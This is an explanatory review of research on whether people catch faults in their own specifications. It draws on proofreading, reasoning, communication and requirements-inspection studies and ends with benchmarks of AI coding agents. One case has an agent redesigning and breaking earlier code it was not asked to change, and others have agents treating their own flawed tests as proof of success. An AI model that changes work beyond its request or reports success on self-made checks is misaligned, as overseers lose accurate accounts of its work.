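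Burgoyne compared the planted errors to unwanted changes by an editor, and their closest match in AI oversight is an execution fault. In several of these experiments, authors did at least as well as other readers at finding planted errors, so they may be good at noticing execution faults. The comparison is loose, because the students had written almost every word they were checking, while a person who delegates a report or a program reads wording that the system chose. Too much familiarity with the wording is therefore a greater risk when people reread their own instructions than when they review the system's output.

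### Errors that writers made themselves

A few classroom studies used mistakes that writers had made themselves. *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* (2010) asked ten- and eleven-year-olds to write a story and then correct both their own errors and errors that researchers had inserted in another text. The children corrected somewhat fewer of their own errors than of the inserted ones, both for errors of meaning and for surface errors such as spelling.

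Author blindness would produce this result, but so could other differences between the two sets of errors. Children's own errors include words they don't know how to spell and ideas they find hard to express, and a classmate might have trouble with them too. The errors researchers inserted may have been easier to recognise. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed classmates to revise the same natural errors that the writers revised.

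Older students showed a similar pattern in a study by G. A. Hull. *Correcting a Standard Paper vs. One's Own Paper* (RayS, 2011), a blog post about teaching English, quotes a summary of the study from a 1985 bibliography. Both skilled and novice college writers corrected more errors in standard essays than in essays they had written themselves. But the summary compares the number of errors writers corrected, not the share of errors they caught, and the standard essays may have contained more errors.

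*Effects of peer-versus self-editing on students' revision of language errors* (Diab, 2010) compared students who edited one another's drafts with students who edited their own. Both groups had lessons in editing. The peer-editing group reduced errors that break a clear rule, such as subject-verb disagreement, more than the self-editing group did. It had no such advantage for wrong word choices or awkward sentences.

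This may be because a classmate can see that a verb is wrong without knowing what the writer meant, while finding the right word may depend on the writer's intention. The classmates may also have lacked the vocabulary to suggest anything better. Either way, having another reader helped only where a rule could settle what was correct. An outsider who reviews an AI system's output without knowing the purpose of the task may be in a similar position.

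Shafto notes in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* that errors of grammar or meaning also demand more attention than spelling errors, because the reader has to connect several words. In the experiment, 24 young and 24 older adults proofread passages by other people. The older adults matched the younger ones on spelling but found fewer errors of grammar and meaning, especially in difficult passages. A careful reader could still recognise these errors from the surrounding text, unlike the analyst's mistake about cancelled bookings.

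## Can people find faults in their own reasoning and instructions?

People often have to question their own beliefs to find a fault in a specification. Most of the proofreading experiments didn't test this, because researchers planted the errors and writers could find them without questioning anything they believed. Other psychology experiments, in which people judged their own arguments, messages, choices or calculations, come closer. They concern assumptions people fail to examine, ambiguities they don't see, or results that differ from what they wanted.

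### Judging one's own argument in disguise

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people are harder on an argument when they think somebody else made it. They recruited 237 people online, gave them five short logic problems with five possible answers each, and asked them to explain their choices. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers. The researchers had written four of these explanations, and the other was the participant's own from a few minutes earlier.

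For the trick to work, participants also had to be shown a false version of their own first answer to that problem. Those who had been wrong saw the correct answer credited to them, and those who had been right saw a common wrong one.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The main analysis covered 108 people who had not, and they rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they were not just dismissing whatever a stranger told them.

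A second experiment, with 174 people, also measured how critical they were of arguments they knew were their own. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an explanation and could change the answer. For one problem, the researchers later presented participants' own explanations as a stranger's. The people who didn't notice had changed only 20% of their wrong answers to that problem and 24% of their right ones while explaining them, so writing out their reasons had not helped them tell good answers from bad. When the same people judged the explanations as a stranger's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

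Trouche and colleagues use the term "selective laziness" for people's tendency to apply lower standards to their own arguments than to other people's. If they are right, a person reviewing their own work may miss a faulty assumption because they never examine it closely, even though they could see the same problem in someone else's work.

The percentages overstate the effect of the disguise. Participants were in effect choosing between the answer credited to them and the answer in the argument, and one of the two was always correct. Someone choosing at random would have rejected half the arguments and been right half the time. In the first experiment, correct answers rose from 41% to 62%, so nearly half the improvement could have come from narrowing five options to two.

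The disguise also changed two things at once. The argument seemed to come from a stranger, and it contradicted what participants thought they had answered. Trouche and colleagues expected the disagreement to matter, because earlier research had found that people judge an argument less strictly when they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related test in which equally strong arguments came from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people judged them, though the test did not compare people's own arguments with other people's. If disagreement makes people look harder, putting a colleague's name on the clinic analyst's request would achieve little, because the analyst would still agree with it. A colleague who shared the analyst's belief about bookings would be just as lenient.

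Leaving out the people who noticed the trick also skewed the sample. In the first experiment, 64% of those who answered correctly noticed it, compared with 41% of those who answered wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical reading that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why their first answers were so poor, if some of them only started to think in the second round, but it would not alone explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

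Critics have also questioned the theory behind the experiments, which holds that human reasoning works best in debate. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agreed that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, but argued that reasoning has since taken on other functions. The experimental result does not depend on this dispute, but it comes from two experiments by the same team, so an independent replication would be valuable.

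### Overestimating one's own clarity

An author can also reason correctly and still write a request that someone else will misread. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey a particular meaning, then judge whether the listener had understood. According to a University of Chicago news article by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, the study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", which doesn't make clear who had the gun. Speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous but still overestimated how often listeners understood them.

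Schonwlad reports that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, and that speakers were wrong in 46% of the cases where they thought the listener had understood. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply that listeners understood more often when speakers thought they hadn't. The figures are consistent if 46% is instead the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought were understood, and if the 12% that Schonwlad gives for the opposite error is the share of understood sentences that speakers thought were misunderstood. On that reading, speakers expected to be understood about 72% of the time and were understood 61% of the time.

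In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues found a wider gap in a preregistered experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers. Speakers said phrases that each had four possible meanings, and listeners tried to pick the intended one. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question or a hint that the listener had been unfaithful. Speakers expected listeners to pick the right meaning 70% of the time, but listeners did so only 44% of the time. Listeners were even more overconfident, believing they were right 85% of the time.

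In 61% of cases, both people believed that the message had got through, and in about half of those cases they were wrong. Lau and colleagues call this overlap "strikingly high", but it is almost exactly what we would expect if the two people's beliefs were independent, since 70% of 85% is about 60%. Two people can often be wrong together because each is overconfident, even if no shared belief connects their errors.

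Email seems to have the same problem. Lau and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Kruger and colleagues in which people who wrote sarcastic emails thought the sarcasm was obvious, while recipients overestimated how well they had understood. A typed request to an AI system provides fewer clues to its meaning than a spoken sentence because the writer can't use tone of voice.

Keysar and Henly found that speakers systematically overestimated how often listeners understood them, but overhearers who listened to recordings and knew what each speaker had meant did not. This suggests that the overestimation doesn't come from knowledge of the meaning alone making other readings hard to imagine. The study comes close to the comparison needed to measure a same-person effect, because the overhearers knew the intended meaning but had not said the sentence themselves.

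However, the overhearers were also not facing a listener. In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness* (Fay, Page and Serfaty, 2010), people reading ambiguous sentences overestimated their success only when a listener was present. The listener's presence could therefore explain the speakers' overconfidence without any effect of authorship. Lau and colleagues' speakers did expect Americans who knew no Chinese to understand their recordings 50% of the time, when the real figure was 35%, but they had made those recordings with a Chinese listener in the room. Someone typing to a chatbot has no person in front of them but does get a reply, so it is unclear which of Fay and colleagues' conditions their situation resembles.

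Familiarity with the listener can make the problem worse. Carter, Epley and colleagues, in *Closeness-communication bias*, found that people overestimated how well they had communicated, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers think people keep track of a stranger's perspective but rely on their own with someone close. An analyst might take less care over a request to a colleague they know well, although the experiments did not test written work instructions.

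People who miss an ambiguity while writing a request may still notice its effects when they review the output. The speakers never learned which meaning their listeners had chosen, and Lau and colleagues are more tentative about conversations, where people can correct misunderstandings. Someone who delegates a task gets feedback, because the output shows how the system interpreted the request. The analyst's phrase "no appointment in 90 days" could refer to the past 90 days or the next 90. If the agent chose the next 90, the list would include patients who came in last week, and the analyst would probably notice. A colleague who had only the request might accept that list. Overconfidence about clarity therefore raises s in the escape formula, the chance that the specification is wrong, but it need not raise a, the chance that the author then misses the error.

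### Accepting a result one did not choose

Authors can correct a misreading in this way only if they notice that the result isn't what they wanted. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found that people can be surprisingly bad at this. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

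Participants spotted only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure was at most 26% when it included everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better than those who had two or five seconds, but still missed most of the swaps.

People's explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some praised features that only the wrong photograph had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

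Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Later studies, some by other groups, found choice blindness for voices, financial decisions and moral opinions. According to Trouche and colleagues, more than half of the participants in the moral opinions study often missed that an answer on their survey now stated the opposite view, and they argued for that view in detail.

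People can also make the reverse error. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they seemed to have reached it through the wrong action. Their judgement of the result evidently depended partly on how they thought they had reached it.

These experiments are a poor guide to a request as definite as the analyst's 90 days, because a preference between two strangers' faces is vague and leaves no record, while the analyst can compare the list with a written number. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form very specific intentions. The findings matter more for the part of the intent the author never wrote down, such as that the clinic's calls were about repeat prescriptions. This knowledge gives the author an advantage only if they remember it when reviewing the list. An analyst loses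 that advantage if they see patients without medication on the list and decide that a general check-up would do them good.

Choice blindness can therefore make authors less useful as reviewers without making them worse than outsiders. It brings *a* closer to *r* for omissions that only the author could notice. It differs from seeing the output and then changing one's mind about what a good result would be, which people can do deliberately.

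### Slips and mistaken beliefs

Research on human error separates failures to carry out a plan from faults in the plan itself. The psychologist James Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, called the first kind slips and lapses and the second kind mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake follows the plan exactly, but the plan can't achieve the goal. Reason considered mistakes much harder to detect, partly because it isn't always obvious what a good plan would look like.

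A specification can contain both slips and mistakes. If the analyst typed 9 days instead of 90, that would be a slip. The agent would list almost every patient at the clinic, and the analyst would notice the error because they still knew what they had meant. Treating every booking as a visit is a mistake in Reason's sense, and an agent that follows the request correctly will reproduce it in the output.

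Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, studied how people catch their own errors while they work. Ten people solved two statistical problems while thinking aloud, and another ten were told to check each step after completing it. They detected 25 of 56 errors. About half of the detected errors were calculation errors, but this doesn't show that such errors are easier to find unless they made up a smaller share of all 56. The checking instructions led people to remove nine errors.

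People who thought aloud caught errors most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. The analyst can catch the mistyped 9 this way, because a list of nearly everyone is plainly too long, but would miss the cancelled bookings if they removed a few dozen names from a list of several hundred. The analyst had no exact length in mind, so the shorter list would look just as plausible.

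*Detection of Everyday Errors* covers a wider range of activities, using a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes to classify how people realise they have gone wrong. But people can only record errors that they or someone else eventually noticed, so a false belief that nobody ever questioned would not appear in the diary. The method is therefore least informative about the errors most likely to survive review.

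### When looking harder is not enough

Trouche and colleagues' results suggest that people often can find a flaw in their own argument but don't. Their participants solved logic problems, which anyone could get right by thinking about what was on the screen. Even so, when participants saw their own arguments for wrong answers presented as someone else's, they accepted about a third of them again.

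The analyst's problem is different because the missing information is in the database. Even if a manager told them that a new colleague had written the request, the analyst could read every word critically and still approve it, because nothing in it contradicts their belief about bookings.

Closer scrutiny could help if it led the analyst to check the belief against something else. The analyst would find the error within a minute of looking at the table, but would first have to think to ask what a row represents.

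Disguising the author's reasoning as someone else's is more likely to help when the author has the facts but reasons badly from them. Suppose the analyst knew that the table included cancelled bookings but decided that these didn't matter, because anyone who cancels will soon rebook. The analyst might accept that argument as their own but reject it from a colleague, since they already know that some patients never rebook.

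When participants in the two experiments judged their own arguments as if they were a stranger's, they also rejected 41% and 43%, respectively, of their arguments for correct answers. An equally harsh reviewer would send back a lot of good work, and the time spent on it could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

Extending the experiment proposed earlier could separate poor scrutiny from missing knowledge. Some authors would review output from their own request after being told that another participant had written the request. Others would know the request was theirs but would first see a description of the database, including the status column. If authors caught more of their errors just because they thought the request was someone else's, poor scrutiny would be part of the cause. If only the description helped, the authors had lacked a fact that they could not have worked out by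 thinking harder. The researchers would need to ask afterwards who had recognised their own request, since about half of Trouche and colleagues' participants said they had noticed the trick.

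## What do requirements-engineering studies show about who finds specification faults?

In most experiments on how well people find faults in specifications, software engineering researchers planted faults in a requirements document and counted how many each reader or team found. A reader working alone often found only about a quarter of them. Extra readers helped less than they would have if everyone missed faults independently, because people tended to miss the same ones. The readers had not written the documents, so these experiments show how hard specification faults are for outsiders to find, but not whether authors do any worse.

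### What counts as a requirements fault

A requirements fault is a specification fault in a document that tells developers what to build. Researchers commonly sort these faults into omissions, inconsistencies, ambiguities and incorrect facts. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, includes two short documents from their experiments, one for a costume shop's stock and orders and one for an automatic missile launcher. Together, the documents contain all four kinds of fault.

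| Class | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The shop's system has no way to update the stock | An idea of what such a system should do |
| Inconsistency | The shop wants customers listed by their children's ages, but its database keeps only names and addresses | Both passages |
| Ambiguity | An aircraft's danger level rises if it is fast and approaching or within 5 km, and the "and" and "or" could combine in two ways | A second way of reading the sentence |
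| Incorrect fact | The launcher allows a difference in range of "2 degrees", although range is a distance | Some knowledge of radar or units |

Omissions seem to be the hardest to find. In one experiment, seven teams of three students looked for 18 planted faults in the two-page costume shop document. Every team missed the same three faults. If the fault numbers in the results match those in the published list, all three were omissions, such as the failure to define what an invoice contains. Of the five faults that at least five teams found, four were inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because 11 of the 18 faults were omissions, so three picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five.

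Kantorowitz and colleagues also discarded an experiment because the instructor had not told students to look for missing information and functions, and the students found few such faults. Some omissions may therefore survive review because nobody thinks to look for them, and better instructions could fix that.

These classes describe what is wrong with the document, not why the author got it wrong. The clinic analyst forgot the cancellations and left the purpose of the calls unstated. Both faults count as omissions, but the analyst is likely to miss the first in review and may well notice the second.

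### Where serious failures begin

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of software for two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz examined the 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that engineers had found late in development, during integration and system testing, and that could have had serious consequences. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human error behind it, and the weakness in the development process that had made that error more likely.

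In about half of these cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main cause was misunderstood requirements, which were also the main cause of missing operations and of wrong values in conditions. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements.

Faults at the interfaces between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other people, often systems engineers, rather than within the team. The most useful reviewer for such a fault may therefore be someone outside the team who knows how the hardware behaves, because another software developer could have the same incomplete information as the author.

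Lutz's figures cover only errors found in late testing. They leave out faults that earlier reviews removed and faults that testing missed, so they can't show what share of all errors began in requirements. "Nearly half" applies only to the errors that involved recognising requirements, not to all the errors.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* attributes 40% of the errors in 55 aerospace incidents between 1962 and 2023 to missing code. Some of that code may have been missing because nobody wrote the requirement, and some because a programmer overlooked an existing one. Lutz and Mikulski point out in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that in spacecraft and other complicated systems, engineers often learn what the software needed to do only after it is in use.

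Claims about what these faults cost are less reliable. Kantorowitz and colleagues repeat cases from a 1985 textbook in which correcting a fault once the software was in use cost 100 to 200 times as much as it would have during requirements analysis. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) looked at how companies had arrived at similar figures and found no explanation for some, including a saving of $1,700 for each fault that inspectors found at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a saving of 1,759 hours of engineers' time on one Hewlett-Packard project. Other companies assumed that every fault found in an inspection would otherwise have reached customers, although later testing would have caught some.

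### More teams, but the same gaps

Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, proposed having several teams inspect the same requirements document separately and then merging their lists of faults. The method depends on different teams finding different faults. Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, tested it with nine teams and a document containing planted faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues report that the document described a railway control system and that each team had three students and six hours. They also report that one team found 35.1% of the faults on average, while all nine together found 77.8%.

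That is a large gain. But if every fault had been equally hard to find and the teams had missed faults independently, nine teams would have found

1 − (1 − 0.351)⁹ ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. The teams missed 22% of the faults, about 11 times as many as this calculation predicts. Kantorowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with their own documents.

| Document and students | Teams | Found by one team | Found by all teams | Expected if independent |
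|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, final year | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final year | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final year | 8 | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, first year | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Costume shop, first year | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% |

The teams worked separately, so the shortfall comes mostly from some faults being hard for everyone. In the escape formula, this means that r, the chance that an outsider misses an error, varies widely between faults. The experiments can't be used to calculate the covariance between r and s, because that requires knowing which faults authors tend to make, and here the researchers chose which faults to plant.

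Kantorowitz and colleagues stress how little the teams' lists overlapped. In the experiment with seven teams and 18 faults, no fault appeared on every list, and most appeared on fewer than half. However, short lists overlap little even when all faults are equally hard to find. If each team finds 39% of the faults, an average fault appears on fewer than three of the seven lists.

To explain the results, Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a model in which some faults have no chance of being found. It estimates that, however many teams looked, final-year students would find at most about 80% of the faults and first-year students about 60%. These limits are uncertain, because a fault that each team had a 10% chance of finding would still escape seven teams almost half the time, and the model could wrongly treat it as impossible to find. The difference between the two groups is more informative.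 First-year students found far fewer faults, although they had no more part in writing the documents than final-year students did, so reviewers who didn't write a document are not much use without some expertise.

### Giving readers different jobs

If similar readers miss the same faults, asking them to read in different ways might help. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this in 1995 with two groups of 24 people. Some read with no set method (ad hoc reading), some used a checklist, and the rest followed scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures that each target a particular class of fault. Basili, Green and colleagues report in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* that the scenario readers found about 35% more faults. They did better on the classes their scenarios covered and no worse on the others. The checklist readers did no better than those without a method.

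Later experiments gave mixed results. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports that an experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies confirmed the advantage of scenarios. Experiments in Bari and Linköping found no advantage, and one at Strathclyde found it for only one of two documents. One document described a car's cruise control, which was more common in the United States than in Europe. A later analysis suggested that this difference might help explain why the American experiments succeeded and the European ones mostly didn't, but the data could not settle the question. If that explanation is right, a reading method may work well only for people who already know something about the subject.

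Basili and colleagues developed a related method, perspective-based reading, in which each reader takes the role of someone who will use the requirements. The tester writes tests, the designer drafts a design, and the user writes a manual. In two runs of an experiment, 26 NASA software developers first reviewed some documents in their usual way and then others from one of the three perspectives.

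In the second run, on documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, the new method raised the average share of faults that one reader found from 24.6% to 32.1%. Basili and colleagues then grouped the individual results into simulated teams of three, with one reader from each perspective. These teams found 62.4% of the faults, compared with 48.2% for teams using the usual method. The improvement in individual scores could explain most of that gain, even without any benefit from combining different perspectives. If the three readers' chances of finding a fault were independent, that improvement alone would raise the team figure by about 12 percentage points, and the actual rise was 14. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone used the usual method first.

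Regnell and colleagues tested the method's assumption that different perspectives find different faults. They gave the same two documents to 30 students, ten per perspective. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found or in which ones. The faults that one group found also tended to be ones that the others found.

According to the published list of who found which faults, each of the 15 readers of the parking garage document found, on average, seven of its 30 faults. If all faults had been equally hard to find and readers had worked independently, two readers would have had about 1.6 faults in common. Pairs with the same perspective averaged 2.7 in common, and pairs with different perspectives averaged 2.6. Six faults were missed by all 15 readers, while the expected number under the same assumptions is less than one.

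This is only one document, and the statistical test was less sensitive than Regnell and colleagues suggest. In their simulations, the test could reliably detect a difference of more than 30 percentage points between two perspectives' chances of finding a fault, or more than 20 points when faults were hard to find. Those are large differences when the average reader finds about 25% of the faults, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

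Still, the result contrasts with the railway signalling study, in which people who read code and people who ran it tended to miss different faults. Running a program gives a tester new information about what it does. Students who played a tester or user had only the same document, and they could not learn what it left out by imagining another role. Asking a colleague to review the clinic's list "as a patient" would probably help less than showing it to the receptionist.

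### The missing authors

In an ordinary inspection, reviewers look for faults and the author repairs them. Porter and colleagues describe the best-known process, which IBM's Michael Fagan published in 1976. It begins with a meeting where the author explains the work's background and purpose to the reviewers. In the clinic, such a meeting could help reviewers if the analyst mentioned repeat prescriptions, but it could also pass on the analyst's mistaken belief that each row in the table is a visit.

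The inspection experiments share the main limitation of the proofreading experiments, because the planted faults were not the writers' own. For example, an analyst and a costume marketing expert wrote the costume shop document, but Kantorowitz and colleagues counted only the faults they had added later, not any mistakes the writers had made.

After the first run of their experiment, Basili and colleagues happened to find inconsistencies in their documents that they had not planted, and they rewrote some ambiguous sentences. They had thought hard about faults in requirements but had evidently missed some of their own. This does not show that they missed them because they wrote the documents, since no second group of equally careful writers checked the same documents.

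They also made sure that the general description at the start of each document had no errors, so that readers could check the detailed requirements against it. The clinic analyst's colleague has only the request, which already contains the mistake. Outsiders in real reviews may therefore find even fewer specification faults than the experiments suggest.

Watts Humphrey's Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their defects and review their own designs and code, provides only limited evidence about how well authors find specification faults. It measures the "yield" of a review as the percentage of the defects present that the review removed. Nobody can count defects that never come to light, so a false belief that survives both review and testing doesn't lower the yield. The training exercises also supply the requirements, so the programmers are mostly looking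 for execution faults. A high yield would show that people can learn to catch many of their own slips, but without outsiders reviewing the same work, it could not show whether authors are better or worse at this than anyone else.

These studies offer little direct evidence for Myers's rule against testing one's own program. His argument from misunderstanding is plausible, and Lutz's results show that misunderstood requirements cause serious errors. But testing the rule would require comparing authors with outsiders on the same specification faults, and none of the inspection experiments described here does that. The experiments support the more modest advice to get additional readers, because even capable reviewers find only some of the faults.

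A fair comparison would also have to control for skill. Carver (2003) notes in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* that inspectors' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique. In Regnell and colleagues' experiment, readers of the cash machine document found between 2 and 13 of its 29 faults. If one author found fewer faults than one outsider, the most likely explanation would be that the outsider was a better reader.

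Training can also make a large difference. Porter and colleagues describe a study by Rifkin and Deimel of three groups of 30 to 35 software professionals who already used inspections. One group took a day-and-a-half course on reading and understanding programs. The defects its customers reported then fell by 90%, while the other two groups saw no change. Apparently, reviewers trained to read the work properly could have found many of the faults that had been reaching customers. The study did not separate specification faults from other kinds.

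### Can it help to know less?

Fagan's inspectors often came from teams working on similar software, on the assumption that familiarity would make them more effective. Daniel Berry, a requirements engineer, argued in 1995 that someone who knows little about the subject can also be useful. People who work in a field share assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, so they may leave these out of the requirements and not notice the omission. An intelligent newcomer has to ask what the terms mean, and the answers can reveal that two experts had been assuming different things.

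Berry's newcomer is ignorant of the subject but skilled at analysing requirements. The first-year students in the inspection experiments lacked experience with software, so their poor results don't contradict Berry's view. The cruise control explanation would be harder to reconcile with it, because it implies that people find more faults in systems they know. Both could be true if people who know a system are better at recognising wrong requirements, while newcomers ask about things the experts never wrote down.

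Niknafs and Berry tested the idea by forming teams with different mixes of people who knew the subject and newcomers to it. Their first results gave some support for including newcomers but were inconclusive. The teams generated ideas for requirements rather than reviewing a finished document, so the experiment did not measure whether newcomers find more faults or find the faults that authors miss.

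In the clinic, a newcomer might ask the analyst what counts as an appointment. The analyst would say it is a visit to a clinician, and the newcomer would have no reason to doubt that. The newcomer would discover the mistake only by also asking the receptionist or looking at the table.

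## What happens when the check is built from the same understanding as the work?

The receptionist and the appointments table could each correct the clinic analyst because neither depends on what the analyst believes about bookings, but a test the analyst writes does. An automatic test runs a program on an example and compares the output with an expected answer. The person or process that supplies this answer is called the test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the test oracle problem. If the expected answer comes from the same misreading as the work, the test passes even though both are wrong.

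### A test for the clinic's list

Suppose the analyst tests the agent's query on three invented patients.

| Patient | Rows in the table | Analyst expects | Query returns | Clinic wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Visit 30 days ago | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| B | Visit 120 days ago | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| C | Visit 200 days ago, cancelled booking 30 days ago | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

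The query passes for all three patients. For patient C, the analyst and the query both count the cancelled booking as a visit, so the test passes even though the count is wrong.

More likely, the analyst would never invent patient C, because they have not thought about cancellations. The test would then contain only A and B, whose expected answers are right, and the query would still pass. Correcting an expected answer would fix the test that includes patient C, but fixing the shorter test would require adding a patient like C.

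Now suppose a colleague corrects the query so that it ignores cancelled bookings. The corrected query lists patient C and fails the analyst's test. The analyst may conclude that the colleague broke the query and restore the old version. A test based on a misreading can therefore reject correct work as well as pass incorrect work. Researchers can find bad tests by running them on a program they know is correct.

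### Tests that agents write for themselves

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten AI models on work from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each. Agents built each request on their own earlier code. Hidden tests from the projects' developers checked each result, but the agents were never told whether they had passed. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with every hidden test passing.

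The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions and treated a pass as a sign that they had finished. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, which implies a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run. Testing may still have helped agents correct mistakes earlier, but a pass at the end was very weak evidence that no mistakes remained.

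Many of these failures had causes other than misreading the request. When Cuadron and Gupta had another model classify them, the most common cause was that the agent had broken something it wasn't asked to change. Tests of the new feature would miss that damage even if the agent understood the request perfectly. About a sixth of the failures were not clearly the agents' fault, because the hidden tests were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

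A false belief can also lead an agent to break existing features. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to extend code that it had written for an earlier request but no longer remembered. It saw that the code was new, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned it. Two tests from the earlier request then failed. Because the agent believed there was nothing to preserve, it also had no reason to test the old behaviour.

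A separate experiment is closer to the clinic example. Four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. Cuadron and Gupta ran each suite on the correct human-written program and, when available, on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that the correct program passed | Suites that wrong programs failed | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
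| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Good suites would score close to 100% in both middle columns. Fable 5's suites rarely caught its own wrong programs, yet the correct program often failed them. A shared misreading would produce this pattern, because the model's tests and code would agree with each other but not with the human's code. But the 13% comes from seven projects and has a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 29%, and GLM-5.2's suites caught most of its wrong programs. The correct program may also have failed some suites for other reasons, since 11% to 24% of each model's suites did not run.

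Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found a similar problem in programs that control industrial machines. They had a model write tests first, then write the code in a separate session without access to the tests. They point out that this controls "information flow, not semantic independence", because the same model reads the same specification both times. In a pilot with 24 tasks and eight models, the reference program fully passed only 75 of the 138 test suites that they could run on it reliably. Most of the individual expected answers were right, but a single wrong one makes a correct program fail the suite.

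These flawed tests were still useful for choosing between programs. Each model wrote five programs per task, and Chen and colleagues compared picking the first that compiled with picking the one that did best on the model's own tests. Across 2,408 combinations of task and model, using the tests turned 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. Tests can help when the five programs contain different mistakes, but not when all five are based on the same misreading of the task as the tests.

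Both versions of the analyst's test have counterparts among the cases where the model's tests picked a wrong program over a correct one. In 21 cases, the wrong program passed more tests than the correct one, which suggests that some expected answers were wrong, as with patient C. In another 15 cases, the two programs tied, and the wrong one was chosen because the model had written it first. In 13 of those ties, both programs gave identical outputs on every test, so changing the expected answers could not have separated them. The tests lacked an input that would reveal the difference, just as the shorter clinic test lacked a patient with a cancelled booking.

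Three AI models checked the specifications in BOBA-Bench, and two engineers reviewed those used by Chen and colleagues. If the specifications were right, a misreading by the model was an execution fault, which someone reading the specification afresh could catch, as with Myers's programmer. In the clinic case, by contrast, the fault is in the request itself.

### Expected answers taken from the work itself

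A test can also miss errors without any misreading, if it gets its expected answer from the program it checks. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width is twice the aircraft's turning radius. A test checked that the flown width was within 6% of the expected width, which it calculated from the aircraft's actual speed using the simulator's own turning-radius function.

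Suppose a fault makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so the pattern shrinks to (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width, far outside the 6% limit. But the expected width shrinks too. If m is the measured width, e is the expected width, and the fault multiplies both by k, then

km / ke = m / e

The ratio stays the same, so the test passes. Adding more examples would never reveal the fault, because the expected answer always changes with it.

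Canedo calls an expected value "state-anchored" if it comes from the code under test, and "specification-anchored" if it comes from an outside source, such as a published procedure. To compare the two, Canedo introduced 46 small faults into the holding-pattern code. The original tests caught 12. The same number of tests caught 21 when the expected values came from published speeds and turning limits instead. Canedo then made the reverse change to tests of a timer elsewhere in the simulator. When those tests took their expected values from the code, they caught 14 of 19 faults, down from 18.

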